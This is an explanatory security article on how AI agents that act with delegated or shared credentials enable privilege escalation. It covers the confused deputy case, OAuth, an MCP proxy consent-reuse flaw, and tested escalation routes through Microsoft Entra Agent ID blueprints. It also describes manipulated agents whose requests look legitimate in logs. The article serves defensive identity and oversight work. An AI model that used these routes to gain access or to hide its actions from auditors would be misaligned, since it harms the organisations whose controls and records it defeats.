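# Privilege escalation through AI agents that act with delegated permissions

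## Permissions, delegation and the confused deputy

Privilege escalation means gaining more access to a system than the people responsible for it intended. In the textbook case, an attacker exploits a bug in a program to run commands as an administrator. AI agents can also make escalation possible without a bug. An agent works in mailboxes, file stores and payment systems with permissions granted in advance or borrowed from its user, and a person can use it to reach data they could not open directly. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, lists this risk as "Identity and Privilege Abuse" in its 2026 top ten for agentic applications.

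An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. The model produces only text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file, the program around the model carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer. The program, not the model, holds the credentials that grant permissions, such as passwords, keys or tokens, and attaches one to each request it sends. An instruction such as "only look at this month's invoices" therefore affects what the model is likely to request, but the credential determines what the file store will allow.

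### How software comes to hold authority

Much of the vocabulary goes back to time-sharing machines, which many people used at once, although some of them were not supposed to see the others' data. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and for that reason also as the "unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, a program or an agent. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, so the right to read a folder does not include the right to write in it. Systems commonly record permissions in access control lists. Each resource has a list of the principals that may use it, and the system checks every requester against that list.

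Saltzer and Schroeder use an airline as an example. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. Boarding staff may also print the full passenger list for their own flights. The airline might withhold the list from the clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. If the clerk gets the list anyway, this is vertical escalation, because he has gained access to a function reserved for a more privileged role. Horizontal escalation stays at the same level of privilege, as when a passenger who may open her own booking opens a stranger's. Both definitions apply however the access was gained, so the clerk would have escalated whether he stole a password or typed a request to a program that runs with the boarding staff's rights.

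Programs that run unattended need a principal too, and administrators usually create an account that belongs to software, called a service account, for them. Several programs or agents often share one, and a record of the account's actions then does not identify which of them acted. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal that several people use, which has the same drawback.

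The same paper contains the best-known statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. They offered it as one of eight design principles that serve best as warnings, so a violation calls for careful review but does not by itself prove a fault.

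The word "job" in that sentence is hard to apply to agents. A payroll program does the same job for years, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new job with each request, and an account that has to work for all of them ends up with their combined permissions, which is more than any single job needs.

### Access tokens and scopes

Suppose Ana, who works in a company's accounts department, wants an invoice agent to use the accounting system for her. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists problems with giving an application a password: the application has to store it, the application gets overly broad access, and the user can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that relies on it. OAuth, the protocol behind many of the screens on which people allow an app into their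 account, replaces the password with an access token, a short piece of data that a program shows to a service to prove what it may do. Version 2.1 is still a draft and would replace the 2012 version.

OAuth defines four roles. Ana is the resource owner, the accounting system is the resource server, the agent is the client, and the company's login service is the authorization server. The agent sends Ana to the login service with a request for access. Ana signs in and approves the request. The login service returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent then attaches this token to each request it makes to the accounting system. It never receives Ana's password. The draft *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026), submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, also treats AI agents as clients and calls OAuth a widely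 preferred way of giving them access.

Each token has a scope, a label for the kinds of action it permits. With a read-only scope, the agent can read invoices but not change them. Hardt and colleagues write that a token should carry fewer privileges than the user who approves it. But OAuth defines no scope values, so a token can be only as narrow as the scopes the service offers. If the accounting system has a scope for reading invoices but none for reading a single supplier's, the agent can read every supplier's invoices.

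An application can also obtain a token in its own name, without any user's approval, for access that an administrator arranged beforehand. This is OAuth's counterpart to the service account. An agent may therefore use the accounting system with authority from Ana or with its own. A token from Ana may name both her and the agent (delegation) or only her (impersonation). These tokens are commonly bearer tokens. Under the IETF's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, anyone who holds a bearer token can use it without further proof, so a copy works as well as the original.

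This design is in tension with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, which requires a check of authority at every access. They advised skepticism toward proposals that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and an access token is such a result. Hardt and colleagues consider it a simplification that the authorization server evaluates the policy only when it creates a token, after which the accounting system only confirms that the token is valid. If Ana moves to another department before the token expires, it can still carry her old rights until then, unless the accounting system checks each token with the login service. Short token lifetimes limit how long those rights can persist. The login service can refuse to issue a new access token when the agent presents a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining access tokens without Ana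 present.

### The compiler at Tymshare

Having two sources of authority at once causes a separate problem. The standard account of it comes from Hardy (1988), who told a "nearly true story", as he called it, in *The Confused Deputy*. The story took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name hard-coded into the program. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory, SYSX.

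SYSX also contained the billing information file, (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned this name supplied it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the home files license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Nobody had broken into anything, and Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. A rule against writing outside the user's directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A rule against writing in SYSX might have blocked users with legitimate access to files there, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. A check for (SYSX)BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed and would have needed revision with every new one. The output code was correct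 until somebody granted the license. To notice the problem, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The user lent it his rights by running it, and the license added rights over SYSX. The compiler should have used the license to write the statistics and only the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it could not specify which authority a given request relied on. The term "confused deputy" comes from this case and describes a program with more authority than its caller that the caller induces to use that authority on the caller's behalf.

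Tymshare's engineers first tried a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler declare whose authority it was using. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But the engineers soon found that some applications needed more than two hats, and they saw no obvious way to extend the idea to the separate mechanisms that governed authority over things other than files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown so complicated that Hardy's last written version contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

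### Ambient authority and capabilities

The arrangement at Tymshare is now called ambient authority. A program exercises ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system grants the request if any of the program's standing rights allow it. The name and the right can therefore come from different sources. At Tymshare, the name (SYSX)BILL came from the user, the right to overwrite the file came from the compiler's license, and the operating system combined them. Unix and Windows still mostly work this way, since a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it. An agent works this way too if its surrounding program attaches the same credential to every request, no matter whose text led to the request. This is why agents fail the way the compiler did.

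Hardy proposed capabilities as the solution to the confused deputy problem. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the rights to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder had described it as a ticket that proves authorization when presented. Each principal holds its own capabilities and cannot refer to an object without one, whereas with an access list the system keeps a record of who may access each object.

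In Hardy's redesign, the compiler holds one capability, for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output passes in a capability for the output file, and the compiler handles no file names. An ordinary user has no capability for the billing file, so he cannot pass one in, and the compiler needs no check to stop him. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe how to get the same effect with standard Unix features. A launcher program with few rights opens the debug file and passes the compiler its file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. A process cannot gain access to a new file by guessing descriptor numbers. The fix works as long as the compiler has no broader permissions of its own to fall back on.

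Hardy had a stake in the argument as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems and performed excellently, but he gives no measurements. His reasoning about the compiler does not depend on those claims. He also warned that when systems added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined drawbacks sometimes outweighed the benefits.

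OAuth is partly a capability system. Like a capability, a bearer token grants access to whoever holds it, but its scope typically covers a kind of action, such as reading invoices, and the client still picks out the particular invoice by name. An agent with one token from Ana and another from its own account is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler, which had authority from two sources. Each request requires a choice between the tokens. If the surrounding program just tries the second token whenever the first one fails, it never decides whose authority the request should use.

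A capability system also does not determine who decides which capabilities to hand over. The Tymshare user knew where he wanted his output, but a person who gives an agent a goal often does not know which files it will need, because finding that out is part of the task.

### Ana's invoice agent

In a hypothetical example, Ana asks the agent to enter a supplier's invoice for payment. Her role permits 12 actions in the company's systems. The agent's service account, which serves the whole finance department, has permission for 40. Ana and the service account have nine permitted actions in common, and the task needs two of them: reading the invoice and creating a draft payment.

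Ana has a set P_user of 12 permissions, the agent's account has a set P_agent of 40, and the task needs a set P_task of 2. The intersection P_user ∩ P_agent has 9 members, including both members of P_task. The union P_user ∪ P_agent has 12 + 40 − 9 = 43. The reachable set is what the agent can do while it works for Ana, and it depends on how the company has connected the two sources of authority.

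| How the agent gets its authority | Reachable set | Actions | Beyond Ana's own rights | Beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own account | P_agent | 40 | 31 | 38 |
| Ana's token, with all her rights | P_user | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Either of the two | P_user ∪ P_agent | 43 | 31 | 41 |
| Both must permit the action | P_user ∩ P_agent | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Both must permit it and the task must need it | P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task | 2 | 0 | 0 |

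When the agent uses its own account, Ana gains a path to 31 actions that are not hers, perhaps approving payments or changing a supplier's bank details. If the agent uses Ana's token instead, that path is closed, but anyone who manages to steer the agent can still reach 10 actions that have nothing to do with the invoice. These include 3 that the agent's account could never perform, such as opening her payslips. An agent that can use both sets of permissions can perform 43 actions. The compiler at Tymshare was in this situation, because the operating system opened a file if either the compiler's or the user's authority allowed it.

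Requiring both permissions would have protected the billing information, since the user had no right to overwrite it. It would also have blocked the writing of statistics to (SYSX)STAT, assuming that ordinary users had no right to write to that file either. Hardy reminds readers who look for other solutions that this file needs protection too. The rule works for Ana because she already has access to everything her task requires. It fails when an agent is supposed to do something for a user that the user may not do alone, such as confirming that a total matches a ledger the user may not read.

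The last row corresponds to least privilege, but it depends on P_task, which nobody has written down. The company's records contain P_user and P_agent, while the only source for P_task is the sentence that Ana typed. A person or program must either turn that sentence into two permissions before the work starts or judge each action as it comes up. Reading the sentence too narrowly stops the work, and reading it too broadly allows some of the 7 actions that the task does not need.

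The counts are also accurate only if the access lists don't change. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether his name is on the file's list, whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. If one of the agent's 40 permissions lets it add members to a user group, 40 is an underestimate. The count should include all of the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can actually do at a given moment, whether or not anyone intended it.

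An agent with only these two permissions can still read a forged invoice and draft a payment to the forger. This misuses access that Ana meant the agent to have, so it is not privilege escalation.

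## What is lost when an agent has no identity of its own

Suppose Ana's agent has drafted a payment on a forged invoice, and an investigator at the company wants to know which agent made the request, for whom and for what task. The accounting system logs each request on one line. It can record only the information it gets from the request and the credential sent with it, so what the investigator can find in the log depends on how the agent logged in.

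An agent without its own identity usually logs in through a shared service account, the user's session or token, or a generic application registration. The made-up log lines below show what the accounting system would typically record in each case.

### Three log lines for one payment

If the agent uses the finance department's service account, the line for the draft payment looks like this:

```
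2026-10-05 14:02:11  account=svc-finance  action=create_draft_payment  invoice=2093  result=allowed
```

Ana's name is missing because the accounting system never received it. The agent's name is missing too, because several programs share the account, so the investigator can only narrow the search to one department's software. There may be no one to ask, since service accounts have no designated owner or expiry date, as Kalyanasundaram (2026) points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*.

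The agent may instead work inside Ana's logged-in session, or with a token that names only her:

```
2026-10-05 14:02:11  account=ana  action=create_draft_payment  invoice=2093  result=allowed
```

This line is more misleading than the first because it looks complete. The system would have written the same thing if Ana had typed the payment herself, so the investigator has no reason to suspect that an agent was involved. If Ana denies drafting the payment, nothing in the log shows whether she is right. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes the same point about every downstream log. The same problem arises with agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, describes their actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

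With a generic application registration, the software that runs the agent has registered with the login service as an OAuth client and received a client ID. All the agents that run on this software use the same ID:

```
2026-10-05 14:02:11  client=office-assistant  user=ana  action=create_draft_payment  invoice=2093  result=allowed
```

Here the investigator at least learns that the request came through a piece of software and that Ana had authorized it. But "office-assistant" is the name of a product, which doesn't identify the agent that made the request. Ana may use the product for both an invoice agent and a travel agent, and her colleagues have their own agents on it. If the application obtained its token in its own name, Ana's name is missing too. South calls a bare client ID uninformative for this reason.

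The task is missing from all three lines because Ana gave her instruction to the agent, not to the accounting system. Giving the agent a separate identity would not fix this by itself. Kalyanasundaram wants each agent to have an audit trail that records who acted, for whom, when and on which resource, but this list does not include what the user asked for.

The agent's software may keep its own log that includes Ana's instruction, and the investigator could try to match the two logs by time, but this is unreliable when several agents use the same account at once. Trust is also a problem. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that with conventional logs, the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record.

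### Stopping one agent, and noticing that it needs stopping

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on telling AI agents apart, gives an example of revocation for people. If somebody steals an employee's laptop, the IT department revokes her access token, and no one else has to change anything. Ana's company cannot cut off the invoice agent alone. Disabling svc-finance stops every program that uses the account. Ending Ana's sessions stops the agent but also logs her out, and the agent may regain access as soon as she logs in again. Blocking the office-assistant application stops it for the whole company. The login service could withdraw only Ana's approval of the application, which spares her colleagues but also stops her travel agent.

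Restricting the agent is no easier. The company cannot remove the 38 service account permissions that the agent doesn't need while other programs depend on them. When the agent works in Ana's session, the company cannot reduce the agent's permissions without reducing hers.

A rule for agents in general has a different problem, because the system must recognise an agent before it can apply the rule. Suppose the company decides that only people may change a supplier's bank details. For requests from account=ana, the accounting system must either allow the change to both Ana and her agent or refuse it to both. It can forbid the change for svc-finance, but this also blocks any ordinary program that imports bank details. The generic registration works better because the company can block the change for office-assistant, as long as people do not also use the product to make such changes by hand.

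Misuse is also hard to notice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker with a stolen token can send requests that appear legitimate to the service. Requests from an agent that someone has manipulated also appear legitimate, because they come from a valid account and ask for permitted actions.

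Monitoring can look for departures from an account's usual behaviour, but a few odd requests hardly stand out in svc-finance because a whole department's software uses it. South describes how one instruction to an advertising agent could turn into hundreds of requests within seconds. Such a burst from Ana's account would once have been suspicious, but it is normal after she has used an agent for a month. A separate identity would give the security team one agent's history to compare new requests with, although a steered agent's requests would still look permitted.

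### One client ID for many MCP clients

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a documented case in which a shared identity leads directly to unauthorized access. An application uses an MCP client to connect to tools offered by an MCP server. Some servers are proxies that pass requests on to another company's service. The protocol's *Security Best Practices*, in the text for version 2026-07-28, describes how such a proxy can become a confused deputy.

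Suppose Ana's accounting system belongs to an outside provider and her agent reaches it through a proxy. Each MCP client registers with the proxy and receives its own client ID. But the proxy uses a single fixed client ID with the provider's login service, no matter which client started the request, so the provider cannot tell the clients apart. The proxy may have no alternative if the login service does not let new clients register automatically.

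When Ana first connects, the provider's login service prompts her to approve the access. Once she agrees, it stores a cookie in her browser to avoid prompting her again. Ana believes she has approved her invoice agent, but the login service has recorded approval for the proxy. If her browser later sends a request on behalf of a different client, the login service recognises the proxy's ID, finds the cookie and skips the prompt. Unless the proxy itself requests Ana's approval, a client she has never approved can gain access to her data. As at Tymshare, a program uses authority it obtained for a different purpose.

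The flaw requires four conditions: the proxy uses a fixed ID, clients can register themselves with the proxy, the login service stores consent in a cookie, and the proxy does not ask the user to approve each client. The fix removes the last condition. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the provider's login service. If a client is not on the list, the proxy must show a consent page with the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. If the proxy stores the user's answer in a cookie, the cookie must apply only to that client ID.

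Version 2026-07-28 also deprecates the form of automatic registration that the flaw relies on. South had separately criticised it for producing large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. A client's ID is of little use to an investigator who cannot find out who is behind the client. Deprecation does not remove the feature from existing software, and according to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the flaw still affects proxies that support it.

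The fix solves the problem with Ana's consent, but the provider still receives the same client ID for every client, so its log doesn't show which one made a request. The request can be traced to a client only if the proxy keeps its own records. AuthZed's *MCP OAuth 2.1 Authentication*, a vendor's page, cites a warning from the security company Obsidian Security that thousands of clients can end up behind one ID. It also cites Obsidian's report of a consent bypass on the MCP server of the payments company Square.

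Some proxies make the record even less clear by forwarding the client's token unchanged instead of obtaining a separate token for the provider. The provider's log may then show a source and identity other than those of the proxy that sent the request, and the proxy may be unable to tell its clients apart. The MCP specification forbids this practice.

The number of proxies that reuse consent is unknown. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through internet search engines. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any login, and 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, which raise the same problems as a shared account if several agents use them. Many of the open servers may be harmless, since most of those in a random sample were tests or demonstrations. The researchers looked more closely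 at 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, but these were the ones they could test, not a random sample. Of the 119, 81 also acted as a client of another service. Consent reuse can arise in this arrangement, but the study did not test for it.

### How many organisations use shared or borrowed identities

The figures on organisations come from surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation. One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts.

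| Identity the agent uses | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174%, which means many respondents gave more than one answer. The 36% can therefore include organisations that have given one agent an identity and run the rest on a shared account. A workload identity belongs to a running program, and may identify a single agent or be closer to the generic registration that many agents share.

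Having its own identity also does not guarantee that an agent has its own permissions. Asked separately what typically determines an agent's access, only 18% of respondents chose the agent's own permissions, while 23% chose those of the person making the request. If an agent misbehaves, 49% would disable the identity it uses, and 42% would shut down the computing environment it runs in. Disabling a shared account also stops everything else that uses it.

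The survey's best-known result is that 68% of respondents cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. That wording comes from the Cloud Security Alliance press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In the survey report, the 68% are respondents who could not do so "very clearly", which is a weaker finding. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. Both results can be true if tracing is possible but takes work, such as matching one log against another.

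The exact percentages may be unreliable. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody checked their systems. Since 18% reported no use of agents, some answers may describe plans or guesses. Even with a random sample of 228 people, the 36% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

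*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites another survey, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and 21.9% treated them as independent identities. The first figure is close to Baron's 43%, but the second is well below the 36%, perhaps because the questions differed. In another CSA survey, commissioned by the identity company Strata Identity, 84% of respondents doubted that they could pass a compliance audit of agent behaviour or access controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Shared and borrowed identities are evidently common, but none of these surveys measures what share of agents use them.

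### Whether an agent needs an identity at all

One objection is that an agent is only the user's tool, like a spreadsheet program, which nobody gives its own account. On this view, if Ana pays a forged invoice with the tool's help, her name is the correct entry in the log, because she chose the tool and answers for the result. Giving agents their own identities also means more credentials to issue, renew and delete. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found companies already had 144 non-human identities for every human one.

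South similarly treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application and applies the established practices for authenticating such applications. It disagrees about who decides what to do. When Ana clicks a button or fills in a form, she leaves a clear record of what she wanted. An agent may have to work out the action from a sentence, a scanned invoice or a long email thread, so the entry account=ana can record a decision that Ana never made. South therefore wants delegation to replace impersonation, with tokens that name both the user and the agent. South also points to agents that work on their own or for a whole team, where no single user's name would be correct. Some vendors, including Microsoft, already offer separate identities for agents.

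This is a convincing argument against a log that contains only Ana's name. The argument does not make her or the company any less responsible, and the proposals for agent identities do not require that. Kalyanasundaram wants every agent to have both a unique identity and a person or team who is liable for it. An identity also does not imply that an agent is a person of some kind. *How to Count AIs* observes that a service only verifies a token and does not check whether its holder is psychologically the same as yesterday.

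The tool view also fits poorly with how organisations say they assign responsibility. In Baron's survey, only 6% would hold the user who started the agent responsible for an unintended action, while 28% named security or IT teams and 25% named developers. A log that contains only the user's name has limited use for those teams because they need to know which agent to examine.

It is less clear what a separate identity would refer to. Otsuka and colleagues note that operators can run many copies of an agent at once, and that its instructions, tools and credentials can all change. The identity Ana's company issues in March may belong to a rather different agent by June, so the investigator would also need to know which version was running. This hardly matters when the agent drafts one payment while Ana watches, because she can explain what happened. But if it processes 200 invoices overnight,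 she may know no more than anyone else who reads the log.

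## Registering agents as separate identities

Ana's company could fill the gap in its logs by giving the invoice agent its own account. The account's name helps the investigator only if no other program can use it, so the agent also needs a way to prove its identity. The company also needs to record who is responsible for the agent, what it is for and when it should stop running.

### What a separate identity contains

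The entry for Ana's agent in the company's register might look like this:

| Part of the identity | Example | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | agent-invoice-07 | Logs can name a single agent |
| Credential bound to the identifier | A private key and a certificate that only this agent's program uses | Services can verify the name, and the company can cut off this agent alone |
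| Owner | The head of accounts payable | Somebody reviews the agent's access and answers for it |
| Purpose | Read supplier invoices and draft payments | A basis for choosing its permissions |
| End date | 31 December 2026 | The account does not outlive its use |

The credential matters because a name is easy to copy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that static keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

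A key pair is harder to misuse. The agent's program creates two mathematically linked keys and keeps the private one to itself. A certificate authority that the company trusts signs a certificate tying the public key to the name agent-invoice-07. When the program connects to the accounting system, it uses the private key to sign data that is different for each connection, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse the signature. The accounting system checks the signature against the certificate. Anyone who steals the private key can still pose as the agent.

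The program signs every request the same way, whatever text led to it, so the signature shows which program sent the request but not whose instruction the model was following.

The account's end date is also separate from the certificate's expiry. The program may renew its certificate every few hours for as long as the account exists, so somebody still has to close the account when the agent is no longer needed.

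No standard specifies what the register must contain. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public which information is essential and whether it should be fixed or last only for a task. A permanent identifier lets the security team compare new requests with a long history. A separate identifier for each task makes it easier to tell one task's requests from another's, but the company has to create and delete thousands of identifiers.

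### The guidance from six cyber agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends that developers make every agent a "distinct principal" that proves its identity cryptographically, with keys or certificates that no other agent uses.

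An organisation should list these identities in a trusted registry, tie each one to authorised roles, and refuse access to any unlisted agent or key. It should also compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, to find unapproved agents and entries for agents that no longer exist but whose credentials an attacker could use.

The refusal rule works only on agents that log in as agents. If Ana lets an unregistered agent work in her browser session, the accounting system receives her credential and doesn't check the registry. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a task, also complicate registration. Either the system registers each one when it starts, or the sub-agents use their parent's key and again share an identity with it.

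For connections between agents and services, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. They say this ensures non-repudiation, so a sender cannot later deny having sent a request. Mutual TLS alone does not ensure this, because once the connection is open, both sides protect messages with shared keys, and either could have produced a given record. Signing each command gives better evidence of who sent it, and the guidance recommends this elsewhere.

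It also calls for credentials that expire when a job is complete and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

The guidance gives advice but no measurements, and its examples are invented. In one, a procurement agent's trusted identity makes an attacker's actions look legitimate in the logs. The agencies consider the relevant standards immature and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, Ana's company should hesitate to let an agent draft payments, even if it registers the agent properly.

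### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID works

Microsoft Entra is a service with which organisations manage their accounts and logins. Entra Agent ID adds accounts designed for agents. Suppose Ana's company runs the same invoice agent in five offices and wants a separate account for each. The documentation from Microsoft describes four kinds of object for this:

| Object | Role | Credentials | Permissions |
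|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Template for all five agents | Yes | Sets which permissions the agents may inherit |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint inside one organisation and creates agent identities there | Uses the blueprint's | Receives the permissions that the agents inherit |
| Agent identity | The account that one office's agent uses | None | Inherited ones, plus any that an administrator grants directly |
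| Agent user | Optional second account, for systems that accept only user accounts, such as mailboxes | No password or passkey | Similar to a person's, with some limits |

Because an agent identity has no credential, logging in takes two steps. The program that runs the Lyon office's agent first sends Entra the blueprint's credential and a request to act as the Lyon agent, and Entra returns an exchange token for that agent. The program then presents the exchange token as proof of the Lyon agent's identity and receives an access token for the service it needs. The service treats the program as the Lyon agent, with that agent's permissions.

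This makes the agents easier to manage, because an administrator can replace one credential instead of five, and a policy applied to the blueprint covers every agent under it. But it falls short of what the six agencies recommend, because the five agents share a credential even though they have separate names and permissions. The company could create a separate blueprint for each agent, but it would then have to manage five blueprints.

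Before Agent ID, an agent in Entra would typically have used a service principal, the kind of account that Entra gives to applications. Microsoft advises against this because it designed service principals for static programs with predictable behaviour. They have no mandatory sponsor, no log entries that mark the account as an agent's, and no blueprint for managing many accounts together. A sponsor is a person who answers for the agent and decides how long it should exist, but only the owner has technical control over it.

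Ordinary user accounts also suit agents poorly. Login policies written for people do not apply correctly to agents, and an automatic clean-up of staff accounts can remove an agent's access by mistake.

These are reasons for better administration more than for a new kind of account. The technical difference is also smaller than the advice suggests. Semperis, an identity security company, examined the data model and found that an agent identity is a service principal with a few extra fields, such as the blueprint's ID and the sponsors. Agents created with some of Microsoft's tools before Agent ID existed still have ordinary service principals, so a company that searches only for agent identities will miss them.

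Agent identities build on the older service principal type, so Microsoft has to block each inherited capability that an agent should not have. For example, service principals have fields for passwords and certificates, and the interface has to reject any attempt to add one to an agent identity. Semperis sees this reliance on individual checks as the main weakness of the design, because a single function that omits a check can give an agent more power than Microsoft intended.

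### Which permissions an agent can receive

Microsoft also limits what administrators can grant to an agent, reasoning that many powerful functions are designed for a careful human administrator. An agent cannot become a Global Administrator, the role with control over an organisation's whole Entra directory. Even with an administrator's approval, it cannot receive certain permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read and change data in Microsoft's cloud.

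In research published in June 2026, the security firm Compass Security tested the limits by trying to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 resources to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. The testers rated six of the allowed permissions, all in Microsoft Graph, as dangerous. This finding is more important than the ratio of blocked to allowed permissions, which is a poor measure of risk because agents need ordinary permissions to be useful and Microsoft set out to block only the most powerful ones.

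Some of the six allowed permissions have much the same effect as blocked ones. Entra blocks Application.ReadWrite.All, which lets a program manage every application in the organisation. But it allows Application.ReadUpdate.All, which lets an agent add a credential to an existing application. The agent could then log in as an application with more permissions than its own. Another allowed permission lets an agent assign roles to others, so an agent that cannot be a Global Administrator can still make somebody else one. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara and file X applies here, since an agent's permissions include whatever it can obtain by changing other people's.

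The role restrictions have similar gaps. Microsoft writes that agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, such as a reader role, but its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. Semperis was able to give agent users three of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged. Compass Security found no restrictions on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where an agent identity could even be the owner of resources.

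It is also hard to see which permissions an agent has. An administrator can grant a permission to a single agent or have all agents inherit it. Inheritance requires that the blueprint allows agents to inherit the permission and that an administrator has approved it for the blueprint principal. Leaving aside roles and group memberships, this gives:

P_effective = P_direct ∪ (P_inheritable ∩ P_approved)

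Suppose the Lyon agent has 2 permissions of its own. The blueprint allows agents to inherit 10 permissions, and the company has approved 6 for the blueprint principal. Only 5 permissions are on both lists, so the agent inherits those 5. If none of these duplicates its own 2, the agent can use 7 permissions. Compass Security found that inherited permissions did not appear on the agent identity's own record, so a reviewer who opened that record would see only 2 of the 7.

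The blueprint can also let agents inherit every permission for a given service, in which case P_inheritable no longer limits anything for that service. If an administrator later approves another of the service's permissions for the blueprint principal, all five agents inherit it, and so do any the company creates afterwards.

### Who controls the blueprint

The shared credential is a greater problem than the gaps in the block list, because anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can log in as every agent under it. Compass Security ran about 460 tests to find out which roles, owners and permissions could change the new objects, and 60 attempts succeeded. The blueprint's owners could perform every tested action on it, and so could holders of the Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles.

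The testers then demonstrated an escalation that started from a blueprint owner's account. They added a new secret to the blueprint and used it to log in as one of its agents. That agent had permission to assign roles, and they used it to make the owner's account a Global Administrator. The attack only works if an agent under the blueprint already has a dangerous permission, but the owner might be a junior developer whose own account has few rights. Every step uses a function that Entra offers.

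AI Administrator is also on Microsoft's list of roles that agents may hold, so an agent with this role might be able to take control of other agents' blueprints. This is an inference from the list and the test results, and Compass Security does not report trying it with an agent.

A second demonstration attacked one organisation from another. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own organisation and sends an administrator in the target organisation a link to approve it. If the administrator agrees, Entra creates a blueprint principal in the victim's organisation, but the attacker keeps the credential. A blueprint principal can always create agent identities, so the attacker creates one, and it inherits the approved permissions. In the test, these permissions were enough to add a credential to one of the victim's existing applications.

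This attack also weakens one of Microsoft's arguments for Agent ID. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, and the attacker met this requirement by naming a valid user in the victim's organisation. The description of the attack doesn't mention that person agreeing. The mandatory field ensures that a sponsor is named, but the company still has to check that the sponsor knows about the agent.

The new account type closed one known escalation route. Semperis recounts earlier research showing that people with the Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator role can add credentials to service principals and gain those accounts' permissions. In Compass Security's tests, neither role could control agent objects.

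The research took about two weeks, on a product that was changing quickly, and did not consider Conditional Access, the Entra feature that can block logins under set conditions. It shows that the attacks are possible, but not how many organisations have a blueprint with a poorly protected owner and a powerful agent. The recommendations are to treat blueprint owners like other highly privileged accounts when their agents have powerful permissions, and to check the publisher and purpose of any blueprint from outside the organisation before approving it.

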